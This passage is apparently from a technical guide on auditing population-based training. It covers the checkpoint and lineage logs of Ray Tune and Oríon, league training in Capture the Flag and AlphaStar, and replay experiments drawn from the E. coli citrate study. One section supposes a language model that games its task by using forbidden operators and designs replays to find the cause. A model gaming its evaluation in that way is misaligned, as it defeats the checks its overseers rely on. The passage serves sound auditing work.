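The guide warns that the result will differ because the replay does not load checkpoints from other members, but this is only part of the explanation. Along a single lineage, each copy moves a model to another slot, where its training continues, so a replay that continues from its own checkpoint follows the same path. The replay differs mainly because it has new starting weights and new randomness, and lacks the selection that favoured lucky draws in the original run. Xu and colleagues' population of language models likewise outperformed new models trained with its final settings.

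The sample checkpoint in Ray's guide contains the weights, the optimiser state and the step number. A more faithful replay would also need the random-number state and the position in the data, which developers can add because they write the checkpointing code themselves.

The logged settings may also differ from those the model used. In the guide's image-generation example, each network is supposed to start with a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, but the code creates both optimisers with a default rate of 0.01 and applies the configured rates only after it loads a checkpoint. Until then, each member trains at 20 to 100 times its configured rate. Replaying the run with the same code would repeat the error, but replaying the logged schedule in other software would produce a different model.

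Ray's results wouldn't necessarily reveal such a mistake. In the guide's simpler example, the training function reports the learning rate from the configuration, not from the optimiser. A strange value in the log isn't always an error, though. Kai_Yun asked for batch sizes in multiples of 128 but found 153 and 307 in the log. The developer explained that mutation had multiplied 128 and 256 by 1.2 and rounded down.

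Ray keeps all checkpoints by default, which helps later audits, but many teams will limit the number to save space. The guide's main example runs for 50 iterations, saves a checkpoint every five, and keeps only four per population member. If the limit is very low, deletion can interrupt training. In *ValueError*, a thread on Ray's forum, a population member tried to copy a checkpoint that Ray had already deleted. A Ray developer recommended keeping more checkpoints, measuring the comparison interval in iterations instead of seconds, or making all members wait for each other.

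Even when the checkpoint survives, it can be hard to find. Ray numbers checkpoint folders in the order it saved them, so the iteration in a log line does not identify the folder.

### Oríon's lineage tree

Oríon, another open-source tool for tuning hyperparameters, stores the genealogy as a tree. Like the Google service, it gives every training segment its own entry. When a copy of a stronger trial replaces a weak one, the new entry links to its "parent", the trial that supplied the weights, and its "base", the trial that the copy replaced. The replaced trial also links to the new one, so an auditor can trace the replacement in either direction.

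The name of Oríon's function "get_true_ancestor" can mislead. When there has been a copy, the function returns the base rather than the parent, so it follows the sequence of trials in one worker. This is useful for comparing workers but gives the wrong lineage for the weights. To trace the weights, an auditor should follow the parent links instead.

Oríon also accepts a seed and can save and restore the state of its algorithm. When a copied model crashes, Oríon goes back to the replaced trial and decides again. The replaced trial can then link to several copies, which preserves a record of the failed attempts.

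### A minimum record for a selection event

None of the three systems is documented as recording everything an auditor would need to check a selection event. The table shows a minimum record, using line 3 of the invented log as the example.

| Field | Example | In Ray's log line? |
|---|---|---|
| Both identities | Member 2 at iteration 30 copies member 3's checkpoint from iteration 30 | Members and approximate iterations |
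| Checkpoint hashes | Discarded model 9c41…, donor 5e07…, restarted model 5e07… | No |
| Scores as seen at the time | Members 0 to 3: 0.64, 0.63, 0.58, 0.66 | No |
| Random draw | Only member 3 eligible as donor; mutation factor 1.2 | Only the outcome |
| Old and new settings | Recipient 0.096, donor 0.010, restarted model 0.012 | Donor's and new settings |
| Code version | Versions of the training, evaluation and selection code | No |
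| Reason | Lowest of four scores | No |

If the donor's hash matches the restarted model's, the copy worked as logged. The hashes should cover the weights and the optimiser's running averages but not the learning rate, since mutation may change it. They should be computed from the numbers themselves rather than the saved files, which can include names or dates that differ between identical models. If a mutation changes the architecture, the program needs a separate hash for each group of weights.

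The log needs to link each score to the checkpoint it measured, which in an asynchronous run may be several iterations old. A later evaluation can test whether the scores were reasonable, but you need the logged values to check whether the program applied its rule correctly.

The program should record the seed and the outcome of each random draw, because a change in timing can assign the same random numbers to different decisions. It should also read the new settings back from the optimiser after the restart. In the guide's image-generation example, this check would have shown the learning rate of 0.01.

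The code version matters because selection software has bugs too. According to Oríon's documentation, its population-based training was broken in version 0.2.4. An auditor who knows only the date of a run can't tell whether it used that version. The reason field identifies copies made after a crash or manual intervention.

The program should also record comparisons that change nothing, leaving the donor field empty. Otherwise, an auditor can't distinguish a member that won its comparison from one that was never compared. The program should write the main record before overwriting any weights, as Ray already does with its log line, and add the restarted model's hash and settings afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the incomplete record will show where to look.

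## Capture the Flag and AlphaStar: when fitness depends on the other agents

An auditor can reproduce an image classifier's score by running the saved model on the same test images. Agents that compete with each other have no such fixed test, because an agent's win rate depends on its opponents, which may still be learning. To check a decision to copy one agent's weights to another, the auditor also needs those opponents, including any that neither gave nor received weights.

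DeepMind published two large systems of this kind in 2019. One trained a population to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The other, AlphaStar, trained a league of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II. In both, the agents learned from their matches, so their opponents affected their training as well as their scores.

### One checkpoint, three scores

A version of rock-paper-scissors shows the problem. Suppose Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each in 80% of games. An agent that plays a copy of itself wins half the time. The table gives each agent's average win rate against three pools of opponents.

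| Opponents | Rock | Paper | Scissors | If the weakest copies the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% Rock, 20% Paper, 60% Scissors | 62% | 38% | 50% | Paper copies Rock |
| 60% Rock, 20% Paper, 20% Scissors | 50% | 62% | 38% | Scissors copies Paper |
| 20% Rock, 60% Paper, 20% Scissors | 38% | 50% | 62% | Rock copies Scissors |

Rock has the same weights in every row, but it is the donor in the first row and the recipient in the third. A parent-child tree would record that Paper copied Rock in the first row, but not that it did so because of the large number of Scissors players.

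The choice of matches can also change the decision to copy. Many games rank players by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate. Suppose Rock has often played Scissors, and Scissors has often played Paper, but Rock and Paper have never met. Rock's odds against Scissors are 4 to 1, and Scissors has the same odds against Paper. Elo multiplies these odds and predicts that Rock will beat Paper at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. A program that relied on the ratings would overwrite Paper with Rock, which Paper usually beats. If all three pairs had met equally often, their ratings would be equal and there would be no reason to copy.

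### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents that learned the game in teams of two. Each agent played about 450,000 games. With four agents in each game, that makes about 3.4 million games in total.

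For each match, the program picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. Each candidate's weight followed a bell curve centred on an expected win rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of one sixth. An opponent that the first agent was expected to beat 94% of the time was only about 3% as likely to be picked as one of equal skill. In the example above, Rock and Paper would therefore rarely play each other, and the mistaken rating could last a long time.

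The same ratings determined who copied whom. The program periodically compared two agents with ratings r₁ and r₂ by estimating how often a team of two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(r₁ − r₂)/400)).

The factor of two appears because a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. The weaker agent copied the better one's network, hyperparameters and internal rewards, even if the two had never played each other. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

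The rule's wording leaves some doubt about when an agent copied another. Jaderberg and colleagues state that the loser copied if an agent's estimated win probability was below 70%. Taken literally, this would trigger a copy even between two nearly equal agents. They may have meant that the better agent's probability had to be at least 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points. With a gap of 35 points, the better agent would win about 60% of the time, so a copy would occur only under the literal reading.

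Evolution also changed the rewards the agents learned from. Each agent had its own reward or penalty for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends them back to base. Gradient updates maximised these internal rewards, while selection favoured agents that won matches. Early in training, the evolved rewards strongly favoured picking up the opponents' flag. Later, this reward fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. Agents defended their own base more often towards the end, in line with the higher penalty. They also often followed their teammates midway through training and then mostly stopped, so the final models alone would not show everything selection had favoured.

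The evolved rewards probably helped. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents from a population with fixed rewards collected an average of 14 flags per match. Pairs with evolved rewards and the same network averaged 23. A network with separate fast and slow memory raised the average to 37.

In a tournament with 40 human players, two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than two of the best agents. Even after 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25% of their games on changing maps. But on one fixed map, they learned within six hours to win consistently by studying the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. The agents had trained on maps that varied from game to game, so their opponents in training had little chance to exploit such habits. A high rating within the population therefore didn't rule out a weakness that people could find.

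*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a post announcing the work's publication in *Science*, includes a picture of the population's family tree. It also reports a test of whether fast reactions explained the agents' success. Strong human players won only 21% of games against agents with an added delay of about a quarter of a second.

### AlphaStar's league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained 12 AlphaStar agents for 44 days. They regularly added frozen copies of the agents to a league, which grew to almost 900 players. The frozen copies no longer learned but could still serve as opponents.

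All 12 agents began as supervised models trained to imitate human games. Each of StarCraft's three races, or factions, had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The team wanted to use the main agents, and the exploiters looked for weaknesses.

| Role | Main opponents | When a frozen copy joins | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and the whole past league | Every 2 billion steps | Continues training |
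| Main exploiter | Current and past main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Restarts from the supervised model |
| League exploiter | The whole past league | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Restarts with 25% probability |

A main agent played at least 35% of its matches against current main agents and 50% against past players. The remaining 15% were against past main agents that it could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there were no such opponents, it played those matches against current main agents.

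In matches against past players, AlphaStar favoured difficult opponents. If x is the agent's estimated chance of beating an opponent, the usual weight is (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. With p = 2 and three opponents that an agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would meet them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these matches. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. For the same three opponents, this gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

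AlphaStar uses a population to shape what each agent learns, but it is not population-based training in the strict sense, because no agent in this league copied a stronger rival and the paper describes no mutation of hyperparameters. An earlier league that DeepMind (2019) described in January did branch new competitors from existing ones. In the final version, each main agent descends in an unbroken line from its supervised model, so most of the information about why the agent changed is in its matches.

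The final agents played on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, and reached Grandmaster level with all three races. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players.

Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, in which each of three players beat the next in at least 70% of games. With 900 players, that would be about one in 40 possible groups of three. About 200 cycles involved only main agents, and the rest included at least one exploiter. A single rating therefore summarizes the main agents reasonably well but the exploiters poorly.

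The AlphaStar team also tested the effect of the opponents directly in shorter runs with one race on one map. Main agents that trained only with each other reached an Elo rating of 1,540 against a separate set of test agents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The main agents used the same learning algorithm in all three cases.

Another comparison also depended heavily on the test. Agents that played only current opponents reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played past ones. But their win rate against the past version they found hardest averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also played past opponents.

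### What the archive needs

Logs like those from Google's service or Ray Tune record the donor, the recipient and their settings. When fitness comes from matches, an auditor also needs the following information.

| Record | Contents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | A checkpoint of every player, including those with no descendants | Re-measuring a win rate |
| Pairings | Teams, map, starting positions and seeds | Finding out who met whom, and how often |
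| Results | Outcome, and the time when the program received it | Recomputing the ratings |
| Matchmaking state | Ratings or win-rate estimates, eligible opponents and the random draw | Explaining why these players met |
| Decision | Copy, freeze or restart, with the rule that caused it | Separating success from a time limit |

The matchmaking state needs its own entry because its estimates change with every result. AlphaStar's central coordinator used them to choose opponents and to decide when exploiters should restart. An auditor could rebuild the estimates from the results, but only with the exact update rule and the order in which the results arrived. The reason for each decision should also be recorded, because a main exploiter could join the league either after winning over 70% of its games, which meant it had found a weakness in the main agents, or after 4 billion steps, when it may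 have found none.

The match log is small, at about 0.7 GB for the 3.4 million games of Capture the Flag if each match takes 200 bytes. AlphaStar's frozen players are also practical to store, because they have stopped learning and need no optimiser state. Each player needs 55 million weights to play, or about 0.22 GB at four bytes per weight, so 900 players would take up about 0.2 TB. The league already had to save these players to use them as opponents.

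Current opponents are much harder to archive. AlphaStar's match-playing machines fetched new weights every ten seconds, so a ten-minute game could involve many versions of the same agent. Over 44 days, this produces about 380,000 versions of each agent, and saving them all would take about 250 TB for the three main agents alone. A team could instead save the weights every hour and log the update number at the start of each match. An auditor could then measure a win rate against a saved version close to the original opponent, which is probably enough unless the result was near a threshold. In Capture the Flag, every opponent was current, so the problem affects the whole run.

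Lineage replay also takes more resources. To retrain AlphaStar's Protoss agent, a team would need the Terran and Zerg main agents at each stage, either archived or retrained. A counterfactual replay would need the whole league, including the frozen players.

### Tencent's attempt to rebuild the league

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) describes an attempt at Tencent to rebuild AlphaStar with far less computing power. The researchers limited the task to one race, Zerg, on one map, and let the agent act without the final AlphaStar's restricted camera view.

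| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X |
|---|---|---|
| Races and maps | 3 races, 4 maps | 1 race, 1 map |
| Network size | 139 million parameters | 20 million parameters |
| Human games for imitation | 971,000 | 309,571 |
| Accelerators | 3,072 TPU cores | 144 V100 GPUs |
| CPU cores | 50,400 | 13,440 |
| Simultaneous matches | 192,000 | 6,720 |
| Training time | 44 days | 57 days |

The Tencent system generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and processed it at about 1/30. The team first copied AlphaStar's roles, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in several repeat runs the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league produced few kinds of unit.

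Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. The restarts were part of the problem, because giving exploiters as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per restart, and with fewer steps they could hardly catch up with the main agent. The rebuilt league also had a smaller network, weaker supervised models and only one race, so its failure doesn't show that the original method was unreliable at full scale.

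The team then changed the method. It trained six extra starting models on human games that featured particular units or tactics, which gave the exploiters more variety. It added hand-written rules for the main agent, such as building a defence after seeing flying units. For the last 15 days, it also penalised agents for diverging too far from versions of themselves about 12 hours old.

The largest departure was that a new exploiter could inherit the weights of an earlier one that beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games, instead of always restarting from a supervised model. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, exploiter 2 is too strong to be a parent at the start of the third period because it wins more than half its games. Exploiter 2 is frozen, but the main agent keeps improving, so by the fourth period exploiter 2's win rate has fallen to 48% and exploiter 4 inherits its weights.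 An auditor could rebuild the tree from the run's agent names, which include the parent's number, but couldn't tell from them why exploiter 2 became eligible.

The full run produced 583 agents and 25.7 million matches. The final agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, but 24 of those wins came against two Master-level players who specialised in other races and were playing Zerg for the test. The other 11 wins came in 12 games against two Grandmasters who specialised in Zerg. The matches were by invitation, so the agents have no official rating to compare with AlphaStar's.

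Tencent's team reproduced the general result that league training can produce a strong player, but only with a modified method and a narrower task. It ran the full experiment once and tested the main changes in separate week-long runs. It also released its code and trained parameters, so others can play against its agents and measure win rates.

### What outsiders can check

DeepMind released less of AlphaStar. The paper's availability statement lists the replays of its online games, the raw Battle.net data, pseudocode for the learning methods, and the network details and hyperparameters. The game environment and the human games used for imitation were already public. The statement does not list trained weights or records of the league's matches. DeepMind has since published some AlphaStar agent code, but this code does not replace the records of the 2019 run.

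Outsiders can recompute AlphaStar's ratings from the Battle.net data and the published rating formula, and they can study its play from the replays. Han and colleagues analysed the replays and found that AlphaStar built only four kinds of fighting unit in Zerg-against-Zerg games: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. The replays cover only games against humans, so its training may have included more variety.

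Outsiders can't use the released files to recount the three million cycles or test which exploiters improved the main agents. In October, DeepMind (2019) stated that league training was fully automated and began only with supervised agents, not with agents from earlier experiments. Outsiders can't verify this from the files either. An auditor would need the starting checkpoints and the coordinator's log of every restart.

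## Replay experiments: from frozen bacteria to evolved programs

A complete log of scores, matches and copies shows what happened in a population, but not which events made the final behaviour likely. Counterfactual replay, which restarts the population from points in its past, can help identify those events. Biologists developed this method, which they call the analytical replay experiment, to explain a rare change in a population of bacteria. Computer scientists have since applied it to evolving programs. Researchers could also use it on population-based training, but it would take a lot of compute.

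### Twelve flasks and a freezer

In 1988, biologists founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population. The bacteria survive freezing, so the samples work much like saved checkpoints.

The medium contains glucose and about 12 times as much citrate. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations none of the populations could use it. Then citrate users appeared in one population, where they made up about 0.5% of the bacteria at generation 31,500. Soon after generation 33,000, they became the majority and the population grew several times larger.

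Citrate use might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that population. If it depended on earlier mutations, later bacteria should be more likely to evolve it than their ancestors. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by restarting evolution from clones frozen at different times. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, a thesis that includes the 2008 article, gives the following counts.

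| Experiment | Replays | New citrate users | Generations of the successful clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates with citrate as the only food, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 to 32,500 |
| The same with many more cells, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

In total, 17 of 3,212 replays produced citrate users. None of the 852 replays that began before generation 20,000 did, compared with 17 of the 2,360 that began later.

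For each experiment, the team calculated the average generation of the successful clones, then shuffled the results a million times to see how often chance alone would give such a late average. The probabilities were 0.9% for the daily transfers, 0.07% for the smaller plate experiment and 8% for the larger one. The larger plate experiment gave the weakest evidence because one clone from generation 20,000 produced citrate users twice. The combined probability for all three experiments was below 0.01%, so the team rejected the idea that the mutation was equally likely in every generation.

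Even if an event never occurs in a replay experiment, the result gives an upper limit on its probability. If a rare event has an expected count of three, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so they put the ancestor's mutation rate at no more than three in 8.4 trillion, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Their estimate for the later clones was 6.6 × 10⁻¹³, almost twice that limit.

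The team tested whether the later bacteria mutated more often in general by measuring the rate of an unrelated mutation, which restores the ability to use a sugar called arabinose. The rate was the same in the ancestor and the later clones, so something more specific had changed.

### Potentiating and actualising events

A potentiating event makes an outcome more likely, while an actualising event directly causes it. Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 29 clones and identified the actualising event for citrate use (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012). The duplication of a stretch of DNA had put a normally silent citrate transporter gene under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. The bacteria grew only weakly on citrate at first, but further copies of the new arrangement let them grow much better.

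The potentiating events were harder to find because they had no known visible effect. The sequences showed that three lines of bacteria had coexisted for over 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved. In the line that later evolved it, 8 of the 37 clones used in the replays produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lines, and the ancestor never produced any. Blount and colleagues therefore inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the three lines separated and one in the successful line.

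The team also tested whether the earlier mutations had made the duplication more likely or had made it more useful once it happened. They inserted many copies of the new gene arrangement into the ancestor and into a clone from each line. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from the successful line grew well, so the earlier mutations had made the new trait work better.

The potential to evolve a trait can also fall. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that citrate use was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, became harmful as the population adapted to glucose, and later became slightly beneficial again. This account draws partly on *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

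The result also depends on the conditions of the replay. Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further citrate users arose in the long-term experiment over the next 20 years. But Blount and colleagues mention another study that obtained new citrate users through prolonged and intense selection for citrate use. A replay of a training run should therefore keep the original rewards, data and selection rule, unless it is meant to test one of them.

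### Replaying every generation of a program's evolution

In computers, replays can be much more detailed. Ferguson and Lalejini's 2026 study used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through mutation and selection. They divide a replay experiment into five steps:

1. Choose an outcome and a population in which it occurred.
2. Save the population's state at the time points of interest.
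3. Restart evolution many times from each saved state.
4. Record whether each replay reaches the outcome.
5. Look for time points where the success rate changes.

Ferguson and Lalejini had programs classify a whole number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. Each population contained 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's fitness was the percentage of the 100 training cases it solved. A perfect solution also had to solve 1,000 test cases not used for selection.

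Only three of 1,000 populations found a perfect solution, while 529 never exceeded a fitness of 75%. This rarity suited the method because if every population had succeeded, the starting conditions would have been sufficient and there would have been no special event to look for.

The first runs saved few records. After choosing the three successful populations, the researchers reran them with the same random seeds and saved every program in every generation. Teams can rarely rerun a large neural-network population this exactly, so they would have to save its states during the first run, before knowing which behaviour they would want to explain.

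For each generation before the solution appeared, the researchers ran 100 replays with new seeds. Each replay continued to generation 200, so one that started at generation 50 had 150 generations left. The share of replays from a given generation that succeeded is the population's potential for success at that generation.

| Population | Solved at generation | Largest rise in potential | Best fitness at that point |
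|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | From 1% to 40% at generation 39 | Stayed at 75% |
| B | 120 | From 5% to 62% at generation 93 | Rose from 75% to 76% |
| C | 172 | At generation 170 | Had been stuck at 99% |

In population A, fitness jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the potential for success did not change substantially. Eleven generations later, the potential rose by 39 percentage points while the best fitness stayed the same. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find the solution. Someone who looked only at the fitness curve would have picked generation 28 as the turning point.

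Population C passed 75% fitness without any rise in its potential, which later fell substantially at times. Then a single event at generation 170 both raised the potential and led to the solution, so an event can be both potentiating and actualising.

Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Population B's early potential varied between 0% and 13%. If the true value had been a constant 5%, 100 replays would usually have given estimates between 1% and 10%, so some of this variation was probably noise. The later jump from 5% to 62% was far too large to be noise.

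The researchers also looked for mutations in the dominant lineages at these turning points. They found two each in populations B and C, but none in A. In A, selection may instead have given a promising program more offspring in that generation, without any change to the program itself. A lineage that records only changes to the winner's ancestors would not show this.

### Narrowing down the event

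The three sets total about 36,700 replays. If each replay continued to generation 200, together they took as much computing as roughly 24,000 full runs. This is practical for small programs, but for systems that need more computing, Ferguson and Lalejini recommend starting with a few widely spaced time points and adding more wherever the potential changes sharply.

In population A, for example, a researcher could begin with every tenth generation from 0 to 70. These eight points would show a large rise between generations 30 and 40. Testing generations 35, 37, 38 and 39 in turn would then locate the jump at generation 39. This takes 12 restart points instead of 75. However, a coarse search can miss a rise that disappears before the next restart point.

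Even when the time of a turning point is known, several changes may have occurred together. In population B, the dominant lineage gained two mutations at the turning point. To separate their effects, a researcher could run engineered replays from two versions of the program, one with only the first mutation and one with only the second. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend running ordinary replays as well for comparison.

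The potentiating change need not look like an improvement. In an earlier experiment with digital organisms, one harmful mutation raised the probability of evolving associative learning by 64 percentage points, though the learning did not appear until 26 steps later in the lineage.

### Why partial snapshots can mislead

Some archives hold only a sample of each population, or just its best member. According to Ferguson and Lalejini, earlier work found that sampling a population biases replay results in consistent ways, so they recommend saving the whole population where possible. A full save matters most when members affect one another, for example when game-playing agents compete.

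The bacterial replays show how such a bias could arise. They started from single clones, and the success rate was much higher in one line than in the other two. A researcher who had frozen only one clone at each time point might have missed that line, or assumed that the whole population had the same potential.

In population-based training, the bias could go the other way. Suppose one of eight members has a skill that makes a certain exploit easier to discover. An archive that holds only the winner's ancestors may contain that member and none of the others. If a researcher fills all eight slots with copies of it, every member starts with the skill, and the exploit will probably appear more often than it would have in the original population. The replay also omits the other seven members, which might have replaced the skilled one.

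### Testing one copying event

The following design applies the method to a population of neural networks. Suppose eight language models learn to solve arithmetic puzzles, and the best final model cheats by using forbidden operators. At hour 20, member A copied member F's weights, and the final model descends from that copy. The replay experiment would test whether the copying made the cheating more likely.

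Before the replays begin, the team needs to define the outcome precisely. It might count a replay as positive if the model with the highest final validation score uses a forbidden operator in at least 5% of its answers to a fixed set of puzzles. It should also repeat the run a few times from the start to check that the behaviour doesn't appear nearly every time.

The team then restarts the whole population many times from just before the copy and many times from just after it. If the selection rule chooses at random among five donors, A will still copy F in a fifth of the replays that start before the copy. Suppose the cheating appears in 60% of replays when A copies F and in 20% when it copies anyone else. The replays from before the copy will then show cheating 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% of the time. Comparing the two sets of replays would give a difference of 32 percentage points, although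 copying F instead of another donor raises the rate of cheating by 40.

An engineered replay avoids this by changing only the donor. A receives the weights and optimiser state of member F in one set of replays and of member B in the other. Everything else stays the same, including A's new hyperparameters and the states of the other seven members. With separate random streams, the two sets can also share most of their random draws.

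With the hyperparameters fixed, the test measures only the effect of the weights. If F's hyperparameters might also have mattered, the team needs four sets of replays, one for each combination of weights and hyperparameters from F and B. This is the same design as for the two mutations in population B of the programming study.

The choice of comparison also affects the answer. B may differ from F in many ways besides its tendency to cheat. An earlier checkpoint of F, saved before the cheating appeared, would be more similar to F but less trained. The team could also block the copy and let A keep its old weights, but A would probably copy another model soon afterwards because of its low score. The team therefore has to state the alternative when it reports a result, such as "F's weights instead of B's".

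If F's weights do make cheating more likely, they might help the population discover the trick, or they might help the trick spread once a model has found it. The team can test this directly by inserting the trait, as with the citrate gene. They can put a model that already cheats into one slot of each population and see how often its descendants take over. If the descendants do equally well with F's weights and with B's, F's weights probably helped the population discover the trick.

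### The cost of looking for a cause

The eight-member language-model population described earlier used 2,112 GPU-hours. Suppose a team restarts it from ten evenly spaced points and runs 20 replays from each. On average, a replay covers half of the original run, so the total cost is

10 × 20 × ½ × 2,112 = 211,200 GPU-hours.

This is the cost of 100 original runs. On the original 32 GPUs, it would take 6,600 hours, or about nine months.

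That run had 82 copying events, so neighbouring restart points would be about eight copies apart. Halving the interval each time could narrow the change down to a single copy with about seven restart points, using roughly as much compute as 70 full runs. But the correct half would have to be identified every time, and 20 replays may not be enough for that.

Testing one suspected copy takes much less compute. Two sets of 20 replays from the middle of the run use 42,240 GPU-hours, as much as 20 original runs. If the team only wants to know whether the cheating spreads within six hours of the copy, it can stop each replay at that point, which reduces the total to 7,680 GPU-hours. The shorter replays don't show whether the final model would have cheated, because the behaviour might die out later or appear by another route.

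The genealogy and archived checkpoints can suggest which copy to test. If F already cheated before the copy and A didn't, that copy is a better candidate than one between two models that both cheated. But the programming study shows that an important event may have no visible effect at the time, so a search based only on behaviour could miss it.

### What twenty replays can distinguish

With 20 replays per set, only large differences between sets are clear. If the behaviour appears in 10 of 20 replays, the 95% confidence interval for its true probability runs from 27% to 73%. The table compares two sets using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the positive results this unevenly.

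| Positive replays in one set | Fewest in the other set for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

This test can easily miss a real difference. If a copy raises the true probability from 10% to 50%, two sets of 20 replays will give a significant result about 74% of the time. If it raises the probability from 30% to 50%, they will do so only about 16% of the time. Detecting the smaller rise with 80% probability takes about 100 replays in each set. If each replay is half a run, this again takes as much compute as 100 original runs, but for a single event.

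By the same reasoning as for the ancestral bacteria, if none of 20 replays shows the behaviour, its true probability could still be as high as 14%. Citrate use returned in only 0.7% of the replays from generation 20,000 onwards. If a dangerous behaviour were equally rare, 20 replays would miss it about 87% of the time.

Scanning ten restart points also involves nine comparisons between neighbours, so one difference may look large by chance. The team should confirm the largest jump with new replays rather than the ones used to find it. It should also count each replay as one observation, even though it produces eight final models.

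### The probability and the single outcome

One objection to replay experiments is that they identify what made an outcome more or less likely, while an investigator often wants to know what caused a single event. Blount and colleagues similarly describe replays as a way to find points in history where the probability of an outcome shifted.

In the citrate population, bacteria that couldn't use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, then died out. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) used replays to investigate why. If such bacteria usually survive in replays started shortly before an extinction, the extinction was unlikely from that state, but those replays can't identify the unlikely event that happened in the original flask.

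Replays can still limit the possible answers about a single case. In the example above, the cheating appeared in 60% of replays with F's weights and in 20% with another donor's. If 100 runs with F's weights were each matched with a run that had the same luck but the other donor, cheating would appear in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. At most 20 of the 60 would have cheated with the other donor, so at least 40 cheated because of the copy. For a run that ended in cheating, the probability that the copy was necessary is therefore at least 40/60, or two thirds.

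The true figure could be as high as 100%, because it might be that none of the 20 that cheated without F's weights would have cheated with them. More replays would make the 60% and 20% more precise but would not narrow this range. The calculation also assumes that the original run was typical of runs from that state. If the log shows that something unusual happened after the copy, the team would need replays from a later point to account for it.

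An event is even less of an explanation when it made the outcome less likely. If a copy reduced the probability of cheating from 60% to 20% and the model cheated anyway, the copy is still part of the model's history, but calling it the reason the model cheated would be misleading.

Ferguson and Lalejini note that nobody yet knows whether the events that matter in one population also matter in others. The potential for success changed in quite different ways in their three populations, even though all three had the same task and settings. A team that finds an influential copy in one training run would therefore have to test other runs before changing its selection rule.

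## Recovering a genealogy when no complete log exists

A team can replay a copying event only if it knows the event happened, but logs can go missing, and an auditor may not trust the ones that remain. Without the third line of the four-line Ray Tune log shown earlier, an auditor would trace the best model to the wrong founder, and the only hint of the gap would be two learning rates that don't match.

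If the team gave each model random marks that its copies inherit, an auditor can compare those marks to see which models are related. Otherwise, the auditor may be able to infer this from the models' weights. Both methods can recover part of the family tree, but not the scores or random draws that led to a copy. Those must be logged during the run, and cryptographic hashes can make later changes to the log detectable.

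### Marks that descendants inherit

*Hereditary Stratigraphy* (Moreno, Dolson and Ofria, 2022) presents a way to make such marks for digital organisms, named after the rock layers that geologists use to date events. Each offspring inherits its parent's whole list of marks, and the program adds a new random number to it. Two individuals therefore have the same marks up to the point where their lineages split and, barring coincidence, different marks afterwards.

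The table applies this to three models from a PBT population. A generation is one training interval, and each mark is one byte, written as two characters.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3c | a1 | 07 | e5 | 92 | 4d | b8 | 16 |
| Model B | 3c | a1 | 07 | e5 | 5f | c0 | 2a | 71 |
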